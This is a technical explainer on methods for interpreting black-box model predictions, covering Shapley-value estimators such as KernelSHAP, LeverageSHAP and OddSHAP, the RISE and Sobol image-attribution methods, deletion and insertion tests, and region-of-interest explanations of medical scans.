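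The coefficients agree only because the formula has no interaction of three features. For f = abc, LIME with equal weights gives each feature 1/4, and KernelSHAP gives each 1/3. LIME's exponential kernel gives steadily less weight to masks that remove more features, but the Shapley kernel is symmetric, so a mask that keeps one feature counts as much as a mask that removes one. With twelve features, each of those masks has 252 times the weight of a mask that keeps six. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) finds that the choice between these two kernels significantly affects how the surrogate distributes non-linear effects among features.

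### From every mask to a sample

Computing the contributions exactly for an arbitrary black box requires v(S) for all 2^d masks, which is more than a billion for thirty features. With marginal removal, averaging over 100 rows of data multiplies the number of queries by 100. Lundberg and Lee show that for a linear model with independent features, a feature's contribution is its coefficient times its deviation from its mean, and fast exact algorithms exist for decision trees. These shortcuts use the model's internals, so for a black box the analyst has to sample masks.

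KernelSHAP draws masks at random, with probabilities proportional to the kernel weights, and solves the same regression on the sample. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that the error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of draws, so halving it takes four times as many. In their test on a function of four features, the error was still shrinking at this rate between 256 and 65,536 draws, even though querying each of the 16 possible masks once would have given the exact answer. The widely used SHAP software library avoids these wasteful repeats by including every mask of a given size when the number of queries allows.

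Sampling masks in pairs reduces the number of queries further. Whenever the sample includes a mask, the analyst also queries its complement, which keeps exactly the features the first one removed. For the scoring formula, the pair {a} and {b, c} gives outputs of 2 and 1. The job adds 2 when it arrives first and 7 − 1 = 6 when it arrives last. The average is 4, its exact Shapley value. The other two pairs give 1 for the savings account and 2 for the record. Adding features alone to the baseline gave 2, 1 and 0, which ignored the interaction, and removing them one at a time gave 6, 1 and 4, which counted it twice. Averaging the two sets of values counts the interaction once, which gives the correct result.

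Mayer and Wüthrich prove that if no interaction involves more than two features, KernelSHAP with paired masks gives exact Shapley values once the sample has enough distinct masks to determine the regression. Under the same condition on interactions, PermutationSHAP, a related method that samples orders of arrival, needs only one order and its reverse. In the table of orders, averaging a, b, c with c, b, a gives the exact values 4, 1 and 2. With a hundred features, the two orders would take 200 masks.

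In *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) explain why pairing also helps when interactions are larger. Any v splits into an odd part, which changes sign when a mask is swapped for its complement, and an even part, which stays the same. Shapley values depend only on the odd part. To see this in the scoring formula, recode each mask entry as +1 for kept and −1 for removed, and use capitals for the recoded entries. The formula becomes

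2.5 + 2A + 0.5B + C + AC

Flipping every sign leaves the AC term unchanged, so the term is even and doesn't affect the contributions. Each of the other terms contributes twice its coefficient, because its entry moves from −1 to +1, which gives contributions of 4, 1 and 2. A regression on paired masks fits the even and odd parts separately, so the even part can't distort the contributions.

In *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, Musco and Witter (2024) change how KernelSHAP samples masks. They observe that its sampling probabilities are a heuristic. With 100 features, it draws masks that keep one feature about 25 times as often as masks that keep fifty. Their method, LeverageSHAP, picks a mask size uniformly at random, then a random mask of that size, and adjusts the regression weights to compensate. These probabilities come from leverage scores, which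 measure how much each row matters to a regression. Musco and Witter prove that a number of masks roughly proportional to d log d is enough for a given accuracy, although the error also depends on how badly the best linear model fits v.

On eight datasets, LeverageSHAP's error was on average about half that of the SHAP library's optimised KernelSHAP. Error here is the squared error divided by the squared size of the true contributions. On the largest dataset, with ten masks per feature, it was 0.118 for plain KernelSHAP, 0.023 for the optimised version and 0.014 for LeverageSHAP. Taking square roots gives typical errors of about 34%, 15% and 12% of the size of the contributions. Most of the improvement over plain KernelSHAP comes from pairing masks and not repeating them, which both improved versions do. In separate tests, pairing alone cut LeverageSHAP's squared error by a factor of roughly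 four or more.

### Flexible surrogates and the bias they leave

All these regressions are less accurate when v is far from linear, because the linear model then has large errors and the result depends heavily on which masks are sampled. Fitting a more flexible model, such as a collection of decision trees, and computing its exact Shapley values can reduce this problem, but it can also leave a bias that remains however many queries are made.

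Suppose an analyst queries all eight masks of the scoring formula and fits a deliberately weak surrogate, a tree with a single split. The best split is on the job, and the tree returns 4.5 with the job and 0.5 without it. The tree's Shapley values are therefore 4 for the job and 0 for both the savings account and the repayment record. More queries can't correct this, because the analyst has already tried every mask. A deeper tree would reproduce this small formula exactly, but a black box with a hundred features may well have structure that no tree of manageable size captures.

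KernelSHAP's linear model also fits badly, but this doesn't bias the Shapley values. When all masks are included, the best linear fit under the Shapley weights and the sum constraint has the same Shapley values as v, however large its errors, whereas a tree's Shapley values may differ from v's.

Witter, Liu and Musco (2025) remove the bias by correcting for the surrogate's errors, in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*. If h is the surrogate, linearity gives

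φ_i(v) = φ_i(h) + φ_i(v − h)

The one-split tree has Shapley values 4, 0 and 0. The residual v − h, which is the tree's error, has Shapley values 0, 1 and 2, so the sum is again 4, 1 and 2. In practice the analyst must estimate the residual's contributions from sampled masks. The residual for each mask counts positively towards the features the mask keeps and negatively towards those it removes, with weights that account for the probability of drawing that mask. A better surrogate leaves smaller residuals and so less random error in the estimate, but the estimate is centred on the right value even when the surrogate is poor.

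The correction works only if it uses masks that the trees were not trained on. Trees fit their training masks too closely, so the residuals on those masks are too small to correct the estimate fully. Witter and colleagues therefore divide the masks into ten groups, train on nine, correct on the tenth, and repeat this for each group. Using every mask for both training and correction is 2.6 to 9.9 times faster with trees, but the error is typically 1.8 times larger.

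With forty masks per feature, the average squared error of the corrected trees was 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's and 3.4 times lower than LeverageSHAP's. After taking the square root, which puts the error in the same units as the Shapley values, the gain over KernelSHAP is a factor of about 2.5. The gain ranges from a factor of about 1.2 on one dataset to nearly 400 on another, and the corrected trees do worse than KernelSHAP when the budget of masks is small. For datasets with thirty or more features, the black box was a random forest, which has exact Shapley values to compare with. This choice also favors the corrected trees, because trees imitate random forests well.

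PolySHAP keeps the regression but adds products of features as extra terms. It splits each interaction's coefficient equally among the features involved, so 4ac gives 2 to the job and 2 to the record. Fumagalli and colleagues explain that the best polynomial fit, like the best linear one, has the same Shapley values as v, so the extra terms add no bias. But sixty features produce about 36,000 terms of up to three features each, and the computing time grows with the square of the number of terms.

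Fumagalli and colleagues' method, OddSHAP, fits only the odd part of v. It first trains trees on the sampled masks to find the important interactions, then runs a regression on the interactions with an odd number of features. The table gives average squared errors with roughly 100 masks per feature. These errors are comparable only within a row because the outputs have different scales.

| Task (features) | LeverageSHAP | PolySHAP, terms up to three features | Corrected trees | OddSHAP |
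|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real estate (15) | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Vision transformer (16) | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Cancer (30) | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Crime (101) | 0.75 | not reported | 0.56 | 0.13 |

OddSHAP had the best average rank over eight tasks, but no method was best on all of them. PolySHAP was about a thousand times more accurate than LeverageSHAP on the real estate data and slightly less accurate on the vision transformer, an image classifier. The corrected trees were nine times worse than LeverageSHAP on the cancer data. A surrogate with no correction had higher error than the corrected trees on all eight tasks, by factors from 1.4 to about 12.

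*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes most of these estimators with one formula. To a first approximation, the error depends only on the probabilities for drawing masks and the surrogate. KernelSHAP and PolySHAP have a surrogate built into their regressions, while the regression-adjusted methods use one that is chosen explicitly. Liu and colleagues' estimator, EASE, uses a pilot sample to choose the mask probabilities and the surrogate that minimise the predicted error. They report lower errors than existing estimators with the same number of queries.

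### Credit for a feature the model never uses

Better estimators give results closer to the Shapley values of v, but v depends on how the analyst removes features. Lundberg and Lee defined their feature contributions, called SHAP values, with conditional removal, but then assumed independent features to make the computation practical. KernelSHAP as people usually run it therefore uses marginal removal.

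Suppose again that the model returns years in work and ignores age, and that the two features have a correlation of 0.8. Suppose also that both averages are 0 and that the average number of years rises in a straight line with age. For an applicant one unit above average on both, the output is 1. Marginal removal assigns 1 to years and 0 to age. With conditional removal, the result depends on the order in which the features are added. If age is first, it receives 0.8 and years receives the remaining 0.2. If years is first, it receives 1 and age receives 0. Averaging over the two orders gives 0.6 for years and 0.4 for age.

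| Years | Age | Output | Marginal: years, age | Conditional: years, age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0.6, 0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | −0.4, 0.4 |

In the last row, the applicant has an average career and an average score, and the model doesn't use her age, but conditional removal gives age +0.4 and years −0.4. These values make sense as an account of what an observer would learn, because her age suggests a longer career than average and her actual record then corrects that impression. They are wrong as an account of how the model computed the score. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) describes the general pattern for normally distributed features. When the features are independent, a feature's contribution depends only on its own distance from the mean, but correlation makes it depend on the other features' values as well.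 Here the contribution of years is its value minus 0.4 times age.

The dummy axiom favors marginal removal only if it is stated as a condition on the model. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) states it this way, so that a feature that never changes the prediction gets zero. Unlike conditional removal, marginal removal satisfies this condition, as the table shows. Shapley's own axiom, however, is about v. Age does change v under conditional removal, so it isn't a dummy, and giving it credit breaks none of his four axioms. Anyone who wants the stronger condition has to argue for it separately, as Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum do when they treat removal as an intervention on the model's input.

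The argument for conditional removal is that marginal removal creates impossible applicants. Suppose age and years are perfectly correlated and always have the same scaled value. One model returns years, another returns age, and a third returns 11 × years − 10 × age. All three give the same score to every applicant who could exist. For someone at 1 on both features, marginal removal gives years and age attributions of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (11, −10), respectively. The last pair describes large opposing effects that no real applicant will experience. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) also warns that marginal removal inflates the apparent importance of correlated variables.

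Conditional removal gives (0.5, 0.5) for all three models. This is more stable, but it can't distinguish a model that uses age from one that doesn't. Conditional contributions therefore can't help a bank show that its model doesn't use age. Marginal contributions are better evidence, though they can't rule out a proxy for age.

*How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) uses asymmetric Shapley values, which average a feature's contributions only over orders that respect a known causal sequence. If age comes before years in work, age is always added first, and conditional removal gives age 0.8 and years in work 0.2. The method gives up the symmetry axiom and requires the analyst to know the causal order. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) describes work that keeps the averaging but replaces conditional expectations with a different projection of the model, which accounts for dependence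 between features and aims to separate their effects more cleanly.

In practice, the choice between conditional and marginal removal often depends on the software's default. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* calls the conditional version standard in the field, while *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, the SHAP library's fast method for tree models, default to the marginal one. Mayer and Wüthrich describe TreeSHAP as conditional and warn that its results usually differ from KernelSHAP's for that reason, so two people explaining the same model may get different contributions because they installed different versions. Marginal removal also takes less computation, which Witter and colleagues give as one of their reasons for using it. The *Semiparametric Inference* paper discusses two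 packages for the conditional version, shapr and xplainfi, but neither provides confidence intervals with established guarantees for the conditional importances it returns. A reader who sees a contribution of 0.4 for age therefore can't tell how much of it comes from error in the estimated distribution.

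## How RISE finds the image regions behind a classification

A 224 by 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, so a regression with one coefficient per pixel would need at least that many queries. LIME avoids this by grouping pixels into superpixels, but its explanation can then only highlight whole superpixels. RISE covers the image with coarse random masks, shifts the mask grid slightly between queries, and averages the results without fitting a surrogate model.

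### Covering one patch at a time

Occlusion is the simplest method of this kind. The analyst slides a grey or black square across the picture, queries the classifier at each position, and records how far the class score falls. This applies one-at-a-time removal to images and has the same weakness.

Suppose a picture has four cells: a left eye, a right eye, a mouth and a stretch of wall. A face detector starts from a score of 0.1, adds 0.6 if at least one eye is visible, and adds 0.2 if the mouth is visible, so the whole picture scores 0.9. Covering either eye alone leaves the score at 0.9, because the other eye is still visible. Covering the mouth lowers the score to 0.7, and covering the wall changes nothing. The occlusion map therefore shows only the mouth, although the eyes together add three times as much to the score.

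In *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021) also use a face to make this point. Hiding one part of the face may barely affect the prediction, while hiding two at once may change it a lot. A larger square would cover both eyes only if they were close together, and the analyst would have to guess the right size in advance.

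### Averaging over random masks

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, define the importance of a pixel as the expected class score over random masks that keep it. They estimate it from N masks:

S(λ) ≈ 1/(N · E[M]) × Σ f(I ⊙ M_i) · M_i(λ)

Here, I is the image, M_i(λ) is the value of the i-th mask at pixel λ, and f is the black box's score for the class. The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, so a mask value of 0 turns a pixel black. E[M] is the average mask value, which is one half if each mask cell is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

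The four-cell picture has only 16 masks, so an analyst can query the model with all of them. The wall does not affect the score, so each row below covers two masks, one with the wall and one without.

| Cells kept, apart from the wall | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0.1 |
| mouth | 0.3 |
| left eye | 0.7 |
| right eye | 0.7 |
| both eyes | 0.7 |
| left eye, mouth | 0.9 |
| right eye, mouth | 0.9 |
| both eyes, mouth | 0.9 |

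The four rows that keep the left eye add up to 3.2, or 6.4 over eight masks. Dividing by 16 × 0.5 = 8 gives 0.80. The right eye also gets 0.80, the mouth 0.75 and the wall 0.65. The eyes now come first because half of the masks remove the right eye, and in those masks keeping the left eye changes the score.

The wall gets 0.65, the average score over all masks, as any irrelevant cell would. RISE values don't sum to the prediction, so only differences between them are informative. Subtracting 0.65 from each cell's value leaves 0.15, 0.15, 0.10 and 0, which are half the coefficients LIME would give these cells if every mask had the same weight. On a fixed grid with equal weights, the two methods would rank the cells identically. In practice their maps differ because they use different regions, weights and samples.

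For real photographs, Petsiuk and colleagues make each mask as follows:

1. Draw a grid of 7 by 7 cells and set each cell to 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 by 256 pixels by interpolation, so that pixels near the border of a cell are dimmed instead of blacked out.
3. Cut out a piece of 224 by 224 pixels at a random offset of up to 32 pixels in each direction.
4. Multiply the picture by the mask and query the black box once.

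RISE does not mask individual pixels at random because slight changes to pixel values can cause large swings in a network's score. Masking individual pixels would also allow 2^50,176 possible masks. The coarse grid reduces this to 2^49, or about 560 trillion, which is still too many to test, so RISE uses a sample. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50, two widely used image classifiers.

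Sampling leaves noise in the map. Some of it comes from the formula, which divides by the expected number of masks that keep a pixel rather than the actual number. If 55 of 100 masks happen to keep the wall, its value rises from 0.65 to about 0.72, close to the mouth's 0.75. With thousands of masks, this error shrinks to around 1%. Petsiuk and colleagues still show failures with background noise, and they report that noisy maps are most common when objects vary in size.

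The maps can still explain odd mistakes. ResNet50 predicted a cow in a photograph of several sheep, and RISE's map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training data had few black sheep, which is plausible but can't be confirmed from the map.

### The deletion and insertion tests

Petsiuk and colleagues also proposed two tests of a heat map that don't need human judgement. The deletion test removes pixels in order of importance, a few at a time, and plots the class probability against the share of pixels removed. If the map ranks the right pixels highest, the probability falls quickly and the area under the curve is small. The insertion test starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a large area is better.

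For the face, RISE ranks both eyes first, then the mouth, then the wall. The score starts at 0.9 and then goes to 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, which gives an area of 0.45. Occlusion ranks the mouth first and ties the other three regions, so its area is 0.50 or 0.65 depending on how the tie is broken.

Petsiuk and colleagues start the insertion test from a blurred picture to reduce the risk that the classifier mistakes the shape of a restored region for an object. On a plain canvas, for example, it might take an oval region for a balloon. In the deletion test, they set deleted pixels to a constant instead of blurring them, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

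RISE's results on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, made it a standard baseline. Grad-CAM, the comparison method in the first row, uses a network's internal feature maps and gradients.

| Method | ResNet50 deletion (lower is better) | ResNet50 insertion (higher is better) | VGG16 deletion | VGG16 insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| Occlusion | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |
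| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |

RISE scored best in every column of the table, but it also used the most queries. LIME used 1,000, and a 64-pixel square moving in steps of 8 pixels fits into the picture in only 441 positions. The table therefore doesn't show whether RISE did better because of its method or because of its larger sample. On VGG16 deletion, RISE led LIME by 0.0034, and RISE's score had a standard deviation of 0.0025 over three runs.

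In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its most important pixel falls inside the box a person drew around the object. On the Pascal VOC photographs, RISE scored 87.3% with VGG16, and the best method with access to the network's internals scored 80.0%. With ResNet50, RISE scored 88.9% and the best such method 90.6%. Fel and colleagues found that always pointing at the centre of the picture scores 69.6%. A correct explanation can count as a miss if the model uses the background, as when a network recognises cars by the road beneath them and the map highlights the road.

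### Dividing the variance among regions

Fel and colleagues wanted to query the model fewer times and to see interactions between regions. They treat each region's mask value as a random variable between 0 and 1, where intermediate values dim the region partway towards a baseline. Random masks make the model's output vary, and Sobol indices, which come from the analysis of physical and economic models, divide that variance among the regions.

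A region's first-order index is the share of the variance that it explains alone:

S_i = Var(E[f | M_i]) / Var(f)

Its total index also includes every interaction that involves it:

S_Ti = E[Var(f | all mask values except M_i)] / Var(f)

With simple on-off masks, the variance for the face is 0.0775. Each eye alone accounts for 0.0225 of it, the mouth for 0.01, and the interaction between the eyes for another 0.0225.

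| Cell | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| left eye | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| right eye | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| mouth | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| wall | 0 | 0 |

The mouth's first-order and total indices are equal, so its effect doesn't depend on the other cells. Each eye's total index is twice its first-order index, which reveals the redundancy that occlusion didn't detect. The totals sum to 1.29 because both eyes' totals include the interaction between them. Fel and colleagues found that the ear tips in a photograph of a lynx mattered only if an eye was visible.

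To estimate the indices, they draw two sets of N masks, A and B. For each region, they copy the masks in A but take that region's values from B. The region's total index is the average squared difference between the outputs for A and for the altered copy, divided by twice the variance. With d regions, this takes N(d + 2) queries. They used an 11 by 11 grid of regions and N = 32, which took 3,936 queries. They chose the masks from a sequence that covers the possibilities more evenly than random draws do.

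This was about half of RISE's 8,000 queries, and the time per image fell from 13.2 to 6.4 seconds. The Sobol maps also stabilized with fewer queries. Their ranking of regions after 7,000 queries had a correlation of 0.97 with the ranking after 10,000, compared with 0.73 for RISE. This suggests that RISE's maps are still quite noisy at the recommended 8,000 masks.

On deletion, the Sobol method did better than RISE for all four networks tested, for example 0.121 against 0.127 on ResNet50V2. Integrated Gradients, which needs the network's gradients, scored 0.123 there and did better than the Sobol method on the other three. Occlusion scored 0.350, worse than the 0.235 for deleting pixels at random. Petsiuk and colleagues reported a much better 0.142 for occlusion on a similar network, so the score evidently depends heavily on the details of the set-up.

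When Fel and colleagues explained the sentiment of film reviews, occlusion, which leaves out one word at a time, got better word-deletion scores than the Sobol method. The Sobol masks removed half of the words on average, often including the few that decided the sentiment. With masks that removed far fewer words, the difference almost disappeared.

Variance has no sign, so a region that suppresses the class can have as high an index as one that supports it. Fel and colleagues offer a variant that takes the sign from the drop in the class score when the region is occluded. But in the face example that drop is zero for each eye, so the variant would erase both eyes from the map.

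Even a good total index gives each region only one number, but a region's value can depend on which others are already visible. The deletion and insertion tests can then favour different orders. For the face, deletion favours removing both eyes first, while insertion favours adding one eye and then the mouth, because the second eye adds nothing. That second order has an insertion area of 0.75 and a deletion area of 0.55, compared with 0.70 and 0.45 for RISE's order.

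Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, search directly for good combinations of regions. Their method, TRACE, samples masks that each keep exactly k regions, retains the highest-scoring fifth, and favours the regions that recur in those masks when sampling the next round. Five rounds of 32 masks take at most 160 queries. The resulting set of regions can serve as the explanation or as the start of a greedy search that adds one region at a time.

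On correctly classified photographs with ResNet-101, starting from TRACE raised the greedy search's insertion score from 0.841 to 0.848 and reduced the number of queries from about 4,080 to 3,730. The deletion score worsened from 0.130 to 0.142, the same conflict as in the face example. The high insertion score is partly a result of how the search chooses regions, because it scores the picture with only those regions kept, which is close to what insertion measures.

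### What a grey patch does to the network

Grey squares, like other fixed baselines, create inputs that differ from the training data. The network may react to the squares themselves, so a fall in the score can reflect both the loss of the covered region and the effect of the square.

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, met this problem when searching for the smallest mask that would sharply lower a classification score. (Their method uses gradients, so the networks are not black boxes in the sense used here.) One mask left a pole intact and added sharp artefacts to the sky. Another, which combined constant colour, noise and blur, added swirls along the rim of a cup. Both lowered the score without removing the evidence, and both would have done well on a deletion test.

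To avoid these artefacts, they used coarse, smooth masks, shifted them slightly at random, and preferred blur to constant colour or noise. RISE's masks are also coarse, smooth and shifted, which should prevent the worst artefacts in the map. The deletion test lacks this protection because it sets pixels to a constant in a pattern determined by the map.

The random-order result gives some idea of the damage. Halfway through a random deletion, half of the object's pixels remain, and people can often recognise an object from that many. Yet the average probability over the whole curve was only 0.235 for ResNet50V2. Much of the fall probably comes from scattered grey pixels and has little to do with which pixels are missing. Comparing methods on the same network cancels only some of this effect, because pixels are deleted in a different pattern for each map. Covert, Lundberg and Lee's experiment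 on handwritten digits showed a related problem, which is that a deletion test favours maps computed with the same baseline as the test.

### Filling the gap with a realistic picture

One response is to replace the removed region with something that could plausibly have been there. *Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) does this with LILI, a version of LIME that passes each masked photograph to LaMa, a neural network trained to fill holes in pictures, before querying the classifier.

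Eight fixed rules for choosing a replacement colour were tried first on a photograph of a sticking plaster. None of them made the plaster the most important superpixel, but LILI did. A fixed rule can fail because the flat colour resembles what it replaces or because the outline of the patch reveals what was there.

To measure realism, they used the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of a network's internal features over two sets of images. A lower distance means the sets are more alike.

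| Method | Replacement | Distance from real photographs | Explanation score (lower is better) | Agreement between runs | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | mean colour of the superpixel | 30.5 | −1.63 | 0.89 | 4.4 |
| LIME-G | DeepFill, an older filling network | 56.5 | −1.74 | 0.72 | 9.2 |
| LILI | LaMa | 6.7 | −1.82 | 0.85 | 12.3 |

To compute the explanation score, the picture is cropped to the regions the explanation marks as important; the score is better when the crop is small and the classifier still recognises it. The table lists both filling methods at their best-scoring settings, with the running times for those settings, but the agreement figures come from a common setting. LILI's gain over plain LIME on this measure is real but modest, because the scores for the middle half of the 100 test images span more than a full point. All the explanations were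 for one classifier, InceptionV3. DeepFill's pictures were less like real photographs than those filled with flat colour, so using a filling network doesn't guarantee realistic pictures.

Filling also adds the risk that the network will redraw the object. In one photograph, a mask covered three rose hips but missed slivers at their edges, and LaMa used the slivers to paint the rose hips back in. The classifier's confidence stayed high, so the region appeared unimportant. Lindl and colleagues expand each mask by a few pixels to hide such remnants. An expansion of 3 pixels worked best, while 8 pixels gave a worse explanation score than no expansion.

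Expansion can't remove the problem entirely, because a good filler uses the rest of the picture. If someone covers one eye of a face, the most plausible filling is another eye. Filling is in effect conditional removal, so it assigns little importance to regions that can be predicted from their surroundings, even if the classifier uses them. Lindl and colleagues leave the use of LILI's filling in other masking methods to future work.

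### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Most of the evidence so far comes from convolutional networks, which analyse an image starting from small neighbourhoods. Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and pass information between distant ones. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested 13 explanation methods on one convolutional network and seven transformer designs, using the same 1,000 photographs.

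The table covers seven of the methods. The averages are over all eight networks, and instability measures how much a map changes after a small change to the picture.

| Method | Needs internals | Pointing game, ResNet-50 | Pointing game, average | Instability, average | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | yes | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| SmoothGrad | yes | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
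| LIME | no | 0.94 | 0.87 | 1.78 | 1.49 |
| Occlusion | no | 0.95 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 11.01 |
| RISE | no | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| Integrated Gradients | yes | 0.92 | 0.77 | 1.12 | 0.48 |
| Plain gradient | yes | 0.82 | 0.71 | 1.15 | 0.03 |

Among the eleven methods that work on all eight networks, LIME ranks third by average pointing score, occlusion fifth and RISE seventh. On ResNet-50, RISE ties for last place. RISE did much better in 2018, though the photographs and the rules for choosing what to explain were different.

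RISE was the most stable of the eleven methods, and significantly more stable than LIME. This stability is not entirely a virtue, because RISE's maps were also very diffuse, and a nearly flat map has little to change. Two tests compared the maps with the effect of removing pixels. One couldn't distinguish the methods. On the other, RISE had the second-highest average and LIME the lowest, but the differences between methods fell just short of significance after correction for multiple tests.

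The pointing results also need caution because the boxes are so large that a random pixel falls inside one about 60% of the time. Nishankar and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test, which measures how much of a map lies within the exact outline of the object. No method scored above 0.60, and Grad-CAM lost most of its lead. They ran this test only for methods based on gradients or feature maps, because RISE, LIME and occlusion required too much computation. With only eight networks, the benchmark can detect only large differences in rank, and it doesn't establish that RISE, LIME or occlusion is better or worse at pointing than the gradient methods.

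The black-box methods outperformed Grad-CAM most clearly on two versions of EfficientViT, a transformer whose attention spreads information across the whole image with less computation than standard attention. Grad-CAM's pointing score fell to 0.70 on the smaller version and 0.55 on the larger, where picking a pixel at random would have scored higher. RISE scored 0.92 and 0.78, occlusion 0.96 and 0.88, and LIME 0.80 and 0.90. Grad-CAM depends on how a network arranges its internal features, and an analyst who doesn't know the architecture can't tell whether that arrangement suits Grad-CAM.

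## How regions of interest guide explanations of medical images

Regions of interest divide a medical image into parts of the body, whereas the grid cells of RISE and the superpixels of LIME rarely match anything a doctor has a name for. A 64-pixel square on an abdominal scan may cover half a kidney, a strip of liver and some fat, so its contribution is hard to describe. Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2026) similarly argue in *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* that occluding brain scans with an arbitrary grid misses how the brain is organised.

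Regions of interest can also reduce the number of queries. If an analyst divides the scan into the liver, the spleen, the pancreas, each kidney and everything else, there are six features and only 64 possible masks. She can query the model with all of them and compute exact Shapley values, which would be infeasible for the 49 cells of a RISE grid. A radiologist can then make sense of a result such as "the left kidney contributed 0.3".

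An analyst can instead use a region to limit the search, so that the masks change only the pixels inside it. This also saves queries, but evidence outside the region can't appear in the explanation. Suppose a tumour classifier starts from a score of 0.1, adds 0.6 if a certain scanner's mark is in the corner of the image, and adds 0.2 if there is a tumour. A scan with both gets a score of 0.9. If the search is limited to the tumour, masking it lowers the score by 0.2. If the software then rescales the heat map so that its highest value is 1, the tumour appears at full brightness, just as it would if the classifier used nothing else. Treating everything outside the region as one more feature would reveal the problem, because masking it lowers the score by 0.6.

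### Confining the search with XAI-CLIP

Alzubaidi, Ammar and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-CLIP*, use regions to limit the search. Their black box is MedSAM, a network that outlines organs in medical images. A second network, MediCLIP, proposes the region. MediCLIP is a vision-language model, which means that its training taught it to match images with text. The procedure has four steps:

1. MediCLIP compares the scan with text prompts such as "abnormal organ" and produces a map of relevant pixels.
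2. The software scales this map to between 0 and 1, smooths it, and keeps the pixels at 0.5 or above as the region.
3. Occlusion, LIME or RISE alters pixels inside the region, and MedSAM segments each altered scan.
4. The software compares each new outline with the original one and builds a heat map from the differences.

Occlusion moves a 64-pixel square in steps of 32 pixels and skips every position that doesn't touch the region. LIME divides the region into superpixels, about 150 for a 512 by 512 scan, and draws 200 to 500 masks. RISE uses 2,000 random masks and leaves every pixel outside the region unchanged.

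A classifier returns a score that these methods can track, but MedSAM returns an outline. Alzubaidi and colleagues therefore use the Dice score, which measures the overlap between two sets of pixels A and B:

Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

The Dice score is 1 for identical outlines and 0 for outlines that don't overlap. Suppose MedSAM marks 1,000 pixels as liver, and with one square covered it marks 800 of the same pixels and no others. The Dice score is then 1,600/1,800, or 0.89, so the square gets an importance of 0.11. The importance measures how much the outline changed, whether or not the original outline was right.

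Like MedSAM, MediCLIP is opaque. People can inspect the region it proposes, but not how it arrived at that region. To help it tell organs apart, Alzubaidi and colleagues added a segmentation network and trained the result on FLARE22, a dataset that supplied 50 labelled scans for training and validation. The proposed regions had Dice scores of 0.64 for the liver, 0.57 and 0.44 for the left and right kidneys, 0.24 for the spleen and 0.16 for the pancreas. Alzubaidi and colleagues say they need only a rough location. But if the proposed and true pancreas had the same area, a score of 0.16 would mean that 84% of the organ lay outside the region, and an explanation confined to that region would miss it.

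### What the XAI-CLIP results measure

The tests used two-dimensional slices from abdominal CT and MRI scans, mainly from the FLARE22 dataset, with further samples from CHAOS and SAROS. The times below were measured on an Apple M1 Max computer.

| Method | Dice, whole image | Dice, region only | Seconds, whole image | Seconds, region only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.68 | 0.99 | 401 | 151 |
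| LIME | often below 0.1 | 0.41 | 420 | 311 |
| RISE | below 0.1 | below 0.1 | 1,040 | 753 |

The reported savings from skipping patches are inconsistent, although skipping them should save time. Alzubaidi and colleagues say that using the region of interest cuts the number of occlusion patches from about 10,000 to between 500 and 2,000, yet computation fell by only 13%. A 512 by 512 image also has only 225 positions for a 64-pixel square moving in steps of 32, fewer than any of these patch counts. On a second computer, RISE appears to slow down from 533 to 803 seconds, but the stated improvement of 33.6% would be correct if the two times were swapped.

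The overlap figures are harder to interpret because the paper defines Dice in two ways. Under one definition, Dice measures the overlap between MedSAM's outlines with and without occlusion. A score of 0.99 would then mean that covering parts of the region barely changed the outline, so the heat map ranks very small effects. It would also be odd for whole-image occlusion to score lower, since covering squares far from the organ should change its outline less.

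Under the other definition, Dice measures overlap with the true outline of the organ. This definition fits the remark that ordinary LIME often failed to locate the organ at all. But a map confined to a region around the organ has an advantage on this measure, because it can't assign importance anywhere else.

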